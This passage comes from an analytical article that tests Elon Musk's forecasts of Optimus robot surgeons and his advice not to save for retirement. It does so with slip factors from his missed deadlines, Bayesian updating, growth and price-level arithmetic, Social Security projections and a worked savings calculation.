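| A person lands on Mars (2011 forecast) | 10 | More than 15 | At least 1.5 | Mid-2030 or later |
| Second-generation Roadster | 3.1 | 9.1 so far | At least 2.9 | Late 2034 or later |
| A Tesla capable of "full autonomy" (2015 forecast) | 3 | 10.3 | 3.4 | Early 2036 |
| A million robotaxis | 1.7 | 7.6 so far | At least 4.5 | Mid-2039 or later |

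The Roadster and the robotaxis, which critics cite most often, give a range of roughly 2034 to 2039. The best match may be a forecast from October 2015, because it also gave three years for a Tesla machine to work without a human. Musk said then that Tesla would have a car capable of full autonomy "in about three years", according to The Independent. The table lists this as achieved in January 2026, when Tesla began recording robotaxi miles with no safety monitor aboard. That date is generous, since customers still have to supervise their own cars.

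Unfinished goals give only a lower limit on the slip factor because their delays are still growing. Statisticians call such records censored, and treating today's delay as final makes a forecaster look more accurate than he is. If Tesla puts its millionth robotaxi on the road at the end of 2030, the slip factor will be 6.9, and the same calculation will give 2046 for the robot surgeons. An abandoned goal, such as the Dragon capsule's trip to Mars, has no slip factor, so a full forecast must also include the probability that the goal is never reached. Among the curriculum teams, 40% gave up.

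The calculation gives absurd results if taken too literally. Every month that Tesla falls short of a million robotaxis pushes the projected surgeon date back by almost two months, even though the taxi delay need not affect surgical robots. The slip factor is also large partly because Musk allowed so little time in 2019. If he had promised the same taxis in five years, the same wait would have produced a factor of about 1.5. Critics also chose the Roadster and the robotaxis as examples because they were so late.

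The calculation is still a useful check on estimates based on the details of the project. Anyone who expects the surgeon forecast to come true only a year late is assuming a slip factor of 1.3. Of the goals in the table, only Starlink had a lower one.

### What is Musk's word worth?

A slip factor uses Musk's record to estimate how long his projects take. The record can also show how much his saying something should change anyone's mind, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to calculate that. In its odds form, the rule is:

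odds after hearing him = odds before × (chance he would say it if true ÷ chance he would say it if false)

Suppose a reader who knows the surgical research gives Optimus a 2% chance of beating the best surgeons by the end of 2028. The odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Suppose also that Musk would be 95% likely to say "three years" if it were true and 80% likely if it were not. To account for his forecast, the reader multiplies the odds by 95/80, or about 1.19. The new odds are 0.0242, which is a probability of about 2.4%.

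Musk's announcement therefore raises the chance by less than half a percentage point. A more careful forecaster might be as likely as Musk to say "three years" when it was true, but have only a 0.05 chance of saying it when it was false. The same words from that person would raise the chance from 2% to about 28%.

The 0.80 is an assumption, but Musk's remarks about self-driving suggest that it should be high. He forecast full autonomy in about three years in October 2015, within two years in January 2016, "next year" in November 2018 and that same year in May 2023. He gave short deadlines whether or not the technology was close, so another one is weak evidence that it is close. If the right figure is 0.50, the 2% rises to 3.7%, which is still low.

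The calculation also shows that Musk's missed deadlines can make his word nearly worthless as evidence, but can't push the forecast's probability below the 2% it had before he spoke. That would require him to be more likely to say "three years" when it was false than when it was true. A reader who gave robot surgeons a 20% chance before hearing Musk should give them about 23% afterwards, even after accounting for his missed deadlines.

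His pessimistic statements deserve much more weight. On the same assumptions, he would have a 5% chance of declining to say "three years" if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false, so if he declined, the 2% would fall to about 0.5%. This fits the Mars case, where he correctly said that a 2026 launch was unlikely.

Musk's overall success rate doesn't give the probability that his surgeon forecast will come true. He met about 35% of the dated goals whose outcome the New York Times could establish, but those goals ranged from Mars landings to car production, and some were far easier than others. Similarly, a weather forecaster who is right 90% of the time about rain hasn't shown that a forecast of snow in July has a 90% chance of being right. The 2% estimate should come from evidence about robots and surgery. If a reader has already lowered it because Tesla's autonomous machines take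 a long time, the same delays should not count against the forecast again.

### Three exponentials

Musk has a substantive argument against judging his new forecasts by his past delays. In the Moonshots interview, he said that a humanoid's usefulness depends on "three exponentials multiplied by each other": AI software, AI chips and the machine's dexterity, according to Singju Post. He added that robots would eventually build more robots, and called the process "recursive". If he is right, Optimus will improve much faster than a sports car or a rocket, and delays to those products will be a poor guide to its timeline.

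A quantity grows exponentially if it keeps doubling in the same amount of time. Suppose, as an invented example, that software doubles in quality every year, chips every two years and dexterity every four. After *t* years their product has grown by:

2^*t* × 2^(*t*/2) × 2^(*t*/4) = 2^(1.75*t*)

Multiplying exponentials adds their growth rates, so the product of three is still an exponential, only a faster one. In this example, the product doubles about every seven months and grows 38-fold in three years. Musk is right that people who picture straight-line progress will underestimate growth this fast.

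But a growth rate gives a date only if we know the starting point and the target. At that rate, Optimus would outdo the best surgeons in 1.9 years if it first had to become ten times as useful, and in 5.7 years if it had to become a thousand times as useful. Musk gave neither the starting point nor the target, and there is no agreed unit for measuring a robot's usefulness as a surgeon.

Multiplication also implies that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, so a robot with half the dexterity and twice the software would be just as useful. That may be roughly true of sorting boxes, where good software can work around a clumsy grip, but it is much less true of stitching an artery. If surgery requires hands four times as dexterous as today's, and dexterity doubles every four years, the hands will be ready in eight years, at the end of 2033. Better software could help by correcting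 the hand's errors as it moves or by helping engineers design a better hand, but faster chips alone wouldn't bring that date forward.

Musk himself reasons this way about data centres. In the same interview he predicted that companies would soon make AI chips faster than they could turn them on, because they would run short of electricity, transformers and cooling. Chip output was growing exponentially and power was not, so he called power the limiting factor. He repeated the point at Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum. The same reasoning applies to a surgical robot, which needs good hands, good judgment and evidence from patients. Better chips don't make patients recover faster or shorten a trial that follows them for a year.

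Robots that build robots could in principle do more than add another exponential. If each improvement also raised the rate of improvement, the doubling time itself would shrink. Musk conceded in the interview that Optimus was not yet building Optimus. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he guessed that the third version could do 10 to 20% of the work that people do in a Tesla factory, or maybe more. If robots took over 20% of the work and the same number of people did the rest, output would rise by at most 25%. That is far from the runaway growth he described, and later versions would have little time to do better by 2028.

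### Has faster AI made the old record misleading?

The outside view works from precedents, so it can miss an outcome that lies outside all of them, as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges. Most of Musk's delays date from years when AI could do little engineering. In 2026 AI proved famous mathematical conjectures, and a forecaster who relied only on how long such problems had stayed open would have been badly wrong. If AI can now do years of Tesla's software work in months, slip factors from 2015 or 2019 may be too high for Musk's 2026 forecasts.

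How much AI could shorten the wait for robot surgeons depends on how much of the work is software. Suppose they would take nine years at the old pace, with half of that time spent on software and half on hardware, manufacturing and trials. If AI makes the software work ten times as fast, the total falls to about five years, so the robots arrive at the end of 2030 instead of 2034. Faster software alone could cut the total to Musk's three years only if software made up at least two-thirds of the work, and at two-thirds AI would have to finish it almost instantly.

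Tesla's own schedules offer some evidence. In spring 2025, Musk predicted that millions of Teslas would be driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026, according to The Independent. Tesla had a little over 1,300 robotaxis in early December, so he was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, even though AI had progressed exceptionally fast that year. In June 2016 he had called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem", and at Davos in January 2026 he called self-driving cars "essentially a solved problem at this point". The second statement was much closer to the truth, but Tesla still had to build the cars, open cities one at a time and check that the software was safe.

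The record for Optimus is a little more encouraging. In spring 2025 Musk hoped the robot would be working outside Tesla by the second half of 2026, which now looks out of reach. At Davos he said Tesla would probably be selling robots to the public by the end of 2027, once they were very safe and reliable and could do almost anything an owner asked. In December 2026 he was still aiming for deliveries around the end of 2027, so the date has barely moved in eleven months. But he now describes the first buyers as companies with repetitive or dangerous work, which is an easier start than selling the public a robot that can do almost anything.

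Faster AI is a good reason to give the early end of the range more weight than Musk's past delays would suggest. But those delays should still count, because many of them came from parts of the work that AI has not yet made much faster.

### What does he gain from an early date?

Musk has said several times that people live better as optimists who turn out wrong than as pessimists who turn out right. He said it in the Moonshots interview shortly before telling people not to save for retirement, and he ended his Davos talk a month later with almost the same line. Gizmodo called it the most disingenuous line of the talk and argued that Musk was a salesman posing as an optimist. Taken at face value, he was recommending an attitude to life, not explaining how he sets dates. But someone with that attitude has less reason to check whether an optimistic date is right.

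Researchers who study late construction projects distinguish honest over-optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately give attractive figures to win approval or money. Both produce dates that are too early, so a list of missed deadlines can't show which one explains Musk's. The explanation also makes little difference to the Bayesian calculation, which depends on how often he would say "three years", not why.

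Musk said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he aims for the most aggressive deadline with a 50% chance of success, "Which means that it'll be late half the time." He compared schedules to a gas that expands to fill its container, because a team given five years for a job will take five years. Verdict says this pressure creates urgency and focus, but warns that it can also burn staff out and damage his credibility with them. According to Fortune (2026), Musk pushed Tesla's workers through what he called "production hell" in 2017 to meet his Model 3 target, and they still missed it.

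A 50% chance of meeting a deadline is a reasonable target for engineers, but Musk's public deadlines have been less reliable than that. If they had a 50% chance, he would have met about half of the goals with known outcomes in the New York Times count, instead of 35%. Even if each deadline did have a 50% chance, a goal that depends on several of them would be less likely to be met on time. Robot surgeons by the end of 2028 would require a useful robot, about a million copies of it, and better surgical skill than any human has. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by then, the chance of all three being ready would be one in eight.

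A deadline that motivates a team can be a bad forecast for everyone else. Tesla's engineers may work harder because Musk says three years. A student choosing whether to apply to medical school can't speed up their work and needs to know the most likely date.

Investors sued over Tesla's Model 3 production target, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Tesla in January 2021. US law shields forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, and the court found that this protection could cover production goals. Factory staff had suggested to Musk that the target was unreasonable, but the court held that such disagreement didn't by itself prove intent to deceive, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*.

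Other investors sued over Tesla's self-driving claims, but a federal judge in California, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed their case in September 2024. She found that most of the statements were legally protected, too general to sue over or not false when Musk and Tesla made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). She classed some as puffery, the legal term for boasts so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on them. These included remarks that Tesla was "aiming to release" the technology that year and that it would arrive "aspirationally by the end of the year". Musk celebrated the ruling, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense*.

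The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit in December 2025 without relying on puffery. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the judges found that at least four of the eight disputed statements about dates were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved them. They also noted that Tesla had told California's regulators he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". He used the same method when he defended the surgeon forecast with three exponentials. The court later refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

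These rulings settle whether the investors had a legal case, but a forecaster can be sincere and legally safe and still be wrong every year. Customers have got further than investors. In August 2025 a court let a group of California buyers sue Tesla together over claims about its self-driving hardware and a promised cross-country drive, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). The decision didn't establish that the buyers were right, but it shows that calling a promise optimistic won't end every case.

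Musk also has a financial reason to sound confident. Tesla's shares closed at a record $481 in December 2025, about double their low in March, although demand for electric cars was weakening. Fortune attributes the recovery partly to his vision for the company, which increasingly rests on robots and self-driving. The Ninth Circuit held that a financial motive was not enough to show fraud, and pointed out that Musk may have sold shares because he needed cash to buy Twitter. A motive doesn't make a forecast false, but it makes Musk more likely to predict an early date whatever the facts are, which is another reason to keep the 0.80 in the Bayesian example high.

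The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025 strengthens that motive. To earn each part of it, Musk must meet a target for the company's market value and another for its products or profits. One of the product targets is to deliver a million robots by 2035. The surgeon forecast requires about that many robots that can perform surgery by the end of 2028.

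## Should anyone stop saving for retirement on the strength of the claim?

Musk's missed product deadlines are a weaker guide to the retirement claim than to the surgeon forecast, because he doesn't control rents or taxes. But a late Optimus would delay any abundance that depends on it.

In October 2024 Musk said he could cut at least $2 trillion from federal spending. By April 2025, when he was leading the government's cost-cutting effort, he expected to save $150 billion. That is only one forecast, but it illustrates how a budget depends on many people who don't work for him.

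The retirement claim has to stand mainly on its economics, which Musk has explained in more detail than the headlines suggest.

### From robots to free goods

Nearly everything people buy costs money partly because companies must pay someone to make, move or sell it. Musk argues that if AI and robots did that work, companies could produce far more at much lower cost. In the Moonshots interview he said that prices depend on the ratio of the output of goods and services to the money supply (Singju Post). If output grows faster than the money supply, prices fall (deflation). If goods and services came to cost almost nothing, nobody would need savings to buy them.

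Economists write the relationship like this:

price level = money supply × velocity ÷ output

In March 2026 Musk forecast that the economy would grow tenfold in ten years, according to a summary from Moonshots with Peter Diamandis. That is about 26% a year. If the money supply grew by 6% a year and velocity (the number of times a year that people spend each dollar) stayed the same, after ten years there would be 1.79 times as much money and ten times as much output. Prices would fall by 82%, so shopping that costs $1,000 today would cost $179.

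Central banks don't have to let that happen. The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, and it could in principle keep prices rising by letting the money supply grow about 28% a year. Musk expects governments to try, and joked that they couldn't waste the money fast enough. People could be equally well off either way, because their standard of living depends on how much their income buys.

Falling prices help only people who have money to spend. In the example above, $10,000 in a bank account would buy more than five times as much after ten years, so deflation by itself rewards people who saved. It also makes fixed debts harder to repay for anyone whose pay is falling. Fortune (2026) points out that deflation would worsen the national debt in real terms, although Musk says AI and robots are the only way to solve the debt problem. That objection is weaker if he is right about growth, because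 total income in dollars would still be 79% higher and the government could tax it.

Savings become useless only if things are free or somebody else pays for them. Musk was vague about who would pay, and admitted that he had not "got this all figured out". His best guess was that prices would drop, and he agreed that the plan was not to tax and redistribute.

By spring he had a different plan. On 17 April he wrote that federal checks providing a "universal HIGH INCOME" were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. In July he told The Economist that governments should "issue people cheques", and that he was fine with paying "trillions in tax" (*Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*).

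The retirement claim now depends more on politics than it did when Musk made it. Competition can lower prices without a new law, but Congress would have to approve the checks and set their size.

Musk says the checks would not cause inflation, because machines would increase output faster than the government increased the money supply. *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, on the website of the basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist, calls this possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". One difficulty is that if the government sends large checks before the robots have increased output, people will have more money to spend on the same goods, and prices will rise.

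### The case for abundance

The best argument for abundance doesn't rely on Musk's word. Economists often describe an economy's output with a formula such as:

output = *A* × *K*^0.35 × *L*^0.65

Here *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. If a country doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by only 27%, because there are fewer people to run each machine. A robot that could do everything a worker does would add to *L* as well. Doubling the machines and the robots would then double output, and because robots could build more robots, the shortage of workers that has always limited growth would disappear.

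AI could raise *A* too. Schrager, who thinks Musk is wrong about retirement, accepts that AI might speed up innovation and even innovate on its own. Khosla argues that AI can substitute for human brainpower, which microchips and the internet amplified (Lichtenberg). Fortune (2025) reports that some economists agree with Musk that AI will push prices down, though perhaps less dramatically.

Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) opposes Musk's proposed checks but calls him "almost certainly right" that AI will put downward pressure on prices. It gives the example of translation, where automation made the service cheaper and people bought more of it.

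Abundance would also make redistribution much easier. A 10% tax on an economy ten times today's size would raise as much as the whole economy produces now. Shared equally, it would give each person an income equal to today's output per person. Critics who call a universal high income unaffordable are often judging it by the size of today's economy.

But tenfold growth in ten years would be unlike anything on record. In her full column, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) reprinted, Schrager notes that growth averaged just under 2% between 1850 and 1929, despite railways, the telegraph and electricity. At 2% a year, an economy takes 116 years to grow tenfold.

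The formula also gives runaway growth only if robots can do every job. If robots did 90% of the work and people had to do the rest, the supply of people would limit output again, and those people could charge a lot for their work.

Reason expects there to be plenty of such jobs. It argues that machines have replaced workers for about 300 years while the total number of jobs has kept rising, and that people like dealing with other people. None of those machines could do everything a person can, so the history is weaker evidence than the magazine suggests. If Reason is right anyway, retirees in 2045 will still pay for other people's time.

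### Rent, care and penthouses

Robots can make more chairs but not more land in the middle of Manhattan, so the price of that land goes up when everybody has more to spend on it. Penthouses are limited too, because each tower has only one top floor, even if robots could build a great many towers. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*, users on X asked Musk how everyone could afford a penthouse, and he stood by his idea.

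Most retirees don't need a penthouse, and robots could make ordinary housing cheaper by cutting the cost of construction. Driverless cars might also make cheap land far from a city more useful. How much rents fall would depend on whether local governments allow new housing.

Housing matters because it is the largest part of most budgets. Shelter accounts for 35% of the consumer price index, the official measure of what urban Americans pay. Food accounts for 13%, energy 8% and other goods 19%. If robots made all food, energy and other goods free, the index would fall by only 40%. The remaining 60% is services, and more than half of that is shelter.

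Nearly three-quarters of the shelter figure is an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, not money they actually spend. A retiree who owns her house outright is therefore far less exposed to rents than a tenant. But paying off a mortgage is a form of saving, and people who took Musk's advice literally might never do it.

Schrager's main example is care. She doubts that even the best robot nurse could replace human company, and she expects people who do work that AI can't, such as caring for the old, to earn more in a world transformed by AI. Her argument is less certain than she makes it sound, because some retirees may well prefer a patient robot to an overworked stranger. But retirees who want a person to care for them will have to pay more.

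She also points out that a cure for cancer would mean more years of retirement to pay for. When Diamandis mentioned a forecast that human lifespans would double within ten years, Musk was unsure about doubling but expected a "significant increase". If medicine advances as he expects but abundance arrives later than he predicts, people will need more savings than they do now.

### Who owns the robots?

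If machines replace workers, the money companies now pay in wages will go to whoever owns the machines, unless competition lowers prices for customers. "Someone still owns the platforms," Jenkin wrote for Fox News. Musk is a good example. SpaceX's stock-market debut in June made him the first trillionaire, and he told Diamandis that his fortune was just a percentage of the companies he had built (Rogelberg, 2026).

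A worker with an index fund also owns a percentage of companies, though a tiny one. Dean Anderson, founder of the New Zealand fund manager Kernel Wealth, said that Musk was "accidentally proving exactly why we should save and invest" (RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026)). Anderson sells investments, so he has an interest in saying this. But if robots take most jobs and the government does not redistribute the gains, people who relied on wages will lose their income while shareholders still have one. Savings would then matter more than they do today, even if goods were abundant.

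Several people who take automation seriously doubt that the gains would reach everyone. Marinescu, who has studied basic income as a response to job losses from AI, worries that the winners will ask why they should pay for other people's problems. Musk's willingness to pay trillions in tax doesn't commit any other owner to do the same. Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of basic income, said on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis that he was not sure how to get a universal high income "without major political realignment".

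However, governments can act quickly when they are frightened. In March 2020 Congress approved checks for most Americans within weeks of the first lockdowns. Tens of millions of people could lose their jobs to AI, and they will still have votes. But the pandemic checks totaled $3,200 per adult over a year, while Musk's plan depends on a generous income for life.

### Prices and pensions in 2026

Prices have not started to fall. When Musk gave his advice, they had risen by 2.7% in 12 months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2025). By May the annual rate was 4.2%, according to the *Consumer Price Index* (2026), which attributed most of that month's increase to energy. The bureau could not give a 12-month figure for October because a government shutdown had stopped it collecting prices a year earlier, but its monthly figures add up to a rise of 2.2% between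 March and October, or about 3.8% a year.

Over those seven months, prices rose by about 2.0% for services other than energy, 2.1% for shelter, and only 0.6% for goods other than food and energy. We would expect this pattern if machines made goods cheaper while rent and personal services stayed expensive, though it began long before modern AI. One year of inflation can't disprove a forecast for 2035 to 2045, but there is no early sign in these figures of the deflation Musk predicts.

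Public pensions are also on course to shrink. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) projects that the trust fund that helps fund Social Security retirement benefits will run out in the last quarter of 2032, three years before the earliest date in Musk's range. The programme's income would then cover 78% of promised benefits, falling to 62% by 2100. Dividing last year's payments by the number of recipients gives an average benefit of about $1,900 a month, so someone receiving that amount would lose around $420 a month from a 22% cut.

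Congress could prevent the cut, as it did when the fund nearly ran out in 1983. But because of the shortfall, Sanzenbacher, one of seven experts whose reactions Business Insider collected, called Musk's message "especially dangerous" and said most Americans should ignore it.

Automation could make the shortfall worse before it helps. Payroll taxes provide about 91% of the retirement fund's income. If robots replaced workers, that income would shrink just as more people needed help. Schrager is more hopeful, because faster growth brings in more tax and gives the government its best chance of paying its debts without cutting benefits. She is probably right about total tax revenue. But payroll taxes raise more only if the growth goes into wages, so Congress would have to find a way to fund Social Security from the profits robots generate.

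### People who stopped saving before

James Ransom, another critic of the claim, cited researchers who stopped saving for retirement during the Cold War. One of the best known is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. He recalled not joining RAND's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. He died in 2023, aged 92.

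Ellsberg knew far more about nuclear war than most people, and the danger was real. His estimate of the risk wasn't necessarily foolish just because no war came. But skipping a generous pension would have made sense only if he was nearly certain he would die early, because he would need the money if he survived.

Retirement savings would be useless if AI brought either catastrophe or abundance. When Musk told people not to save, Diamandis began his reply with "Either we're not going to be here". In July the editor of The Economist reminded Musk that he had once put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, and Musk answered that the risk was "not zero" (*Elon Musk on AI* (2026)). Schrager agrees that nobody would need a pension if AI killed everyone, but says this should not dictate anyone's retirement plan.

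She sees saving as a hedge against an uncertain future. She thinks people will need savings if AI turns out to be like the railways, because markets won't rise enough to make up for what they didn't save. They will need them even more if AI disappoints, because the government will collect less tax and still owe its debts. Her argument is weakest against the extreme abundance Musk has in mind, where robots provide everything, including care. She doesn't prove that this future is impossible, but saving is still useful as a hedge in case it doesn't arrive.

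### What $500 a month buys

Suppose a 45-year-old started putting away $500 a month at the end of 2025, planning to retire at 65, at the end of 2045. If her investments earn 5% a year after inflation, compounded monthly, she will have:

500 × ((1 + 0.05/12)^240 − 1) ÷ (0.05/12) ≈ $205,500

That is in today's money, and she gives up $120,000 of spending over the 20 years to get it. The return is not guaranteed. At 2% after inflation, she would have about $147,400.

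The table compares her with a twin who spends the $500 instead. It assumes the savings earn 2% a year after inflation once she retires.

| When abundance arrives | The saver | The twin who spends |
|---|---|---|
| On time, by the end of 2045 | Gave up $120,000 of spending and may not need her $205,500 | Enjoyed the $120,000 and loses nothing |
| 15 years late, at the end of 2060 | Has about $1,320 a month on top of Social Security until she is 80 | Lives on Social Security until she is 80 |
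| Never | Has about $760 a month on top of Social Security for 30 years | Lives on Social Security for the rest of her life |

People who keep saving may give up some comfort unnecessarily while they are working, but those who stop risk being short of money in old age. Shamubeel Eaqub, chief economist of the New Zealand fund manager Simplicity, told RNZ that people who prepare and are pleasantly surprised can say "yay".

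### What if Musk is probably right?

A person could accept all this and still think that Musk's abundance is more likely than not. Whether she should save depends on how likely she thinks it is, how much her money would grow, and how much more she would value an extra dollar as a poor retiree than she does now. Saving is worthwhile if:

(1 − *p*) × *g* × *v* > 1

Here *p* is the chance that savings will be useless by the time she retires, and *g* is how much an average dollar grows, which in the example is 1.71 ($205,500 divided by $120,000). The last term, *v*, is how many times more she would value an extra dollar in retirement if abundance had not come.

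If she valued both dollars equally, *v* would be 1, and she should stop saving once *p* passed 42%. Someone who thought Musk was probably right would then be correct to spend the money. But people value an extra dollar more when they have less. Suppose she lives on $4,000 a month now and would have $2,000 from Social Security. By a common rule in economics, halving someone's spending doubles the value of an extra dollar, so *v* is 2. She should then save unless *p* is above 71%. If Congress lets Social Security benefits fall to 78% of the promised amount, the threshold rises to 77%.

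So a woman who gives abundance a 60% chance should still save, because each dollar she saves is worth about 1.37 times as much to her, on average, as a dollar spent today. As her savings grow, she will be less poor in the bad futures and *v* will fall, so she might reasonably save less than someone who dismisses Musk's forecast.

She should also make sure that *p* measures the chance that the benefits reach her before she retires, which is lower than the chance that robots can do any job by then. If she sees an 80% chance that the technology arrives by 2045, and a 60% chance that politicians would then share the gains in time, *p* is only 48%. She can therefore believe that Musk is probably right about robots and still think that she will probably need a pension.

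The answer depends on her circumstances. If her employer adds 50 cents to every dollar she saves, the threshold rises from 71% to about 81%. If she owes money on a credit card at 20% interest, she should pay that off first, whatever she thinks of AI. A person of 64 with a large pension has little reason to save another $500, and someone who is seriously ill may have no reason to.

She can also change her mind later. If abundance has clearly arrived by the end of 2035, the early date in Musk's range, she can stop saving, having given up $60,000. If her twin waits until 2035 to see whether Musk was right, and he wasn't, the twin will have to save more than two and a half times as much each month to reach the same $205,500 by 2045.

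Another forecast from Musk would not be a good reason to stop saving. A law that already paid everyone a generous income would be a much better one, especially if it had survived a change of government. Moneywise notes that there is no widely supported policy to guarantee such an income. Falling rents and cheaper care would also strengthen the case for stopping, provided that incomes did not fall just as fast.

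Many Americans can't save $500 a month anyway. Fewer than half of the adults in a Federal Reserve survey said they could cover an expense of $2,000 or more from savings, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The first few thousand dollars they put away would probably go toward car repairs or living costs during a few months without work, long before 2045. Musk told Diamandis that the transition to abundance would be "bumpy", with radical change and social unrest. People will need some money to get through it.
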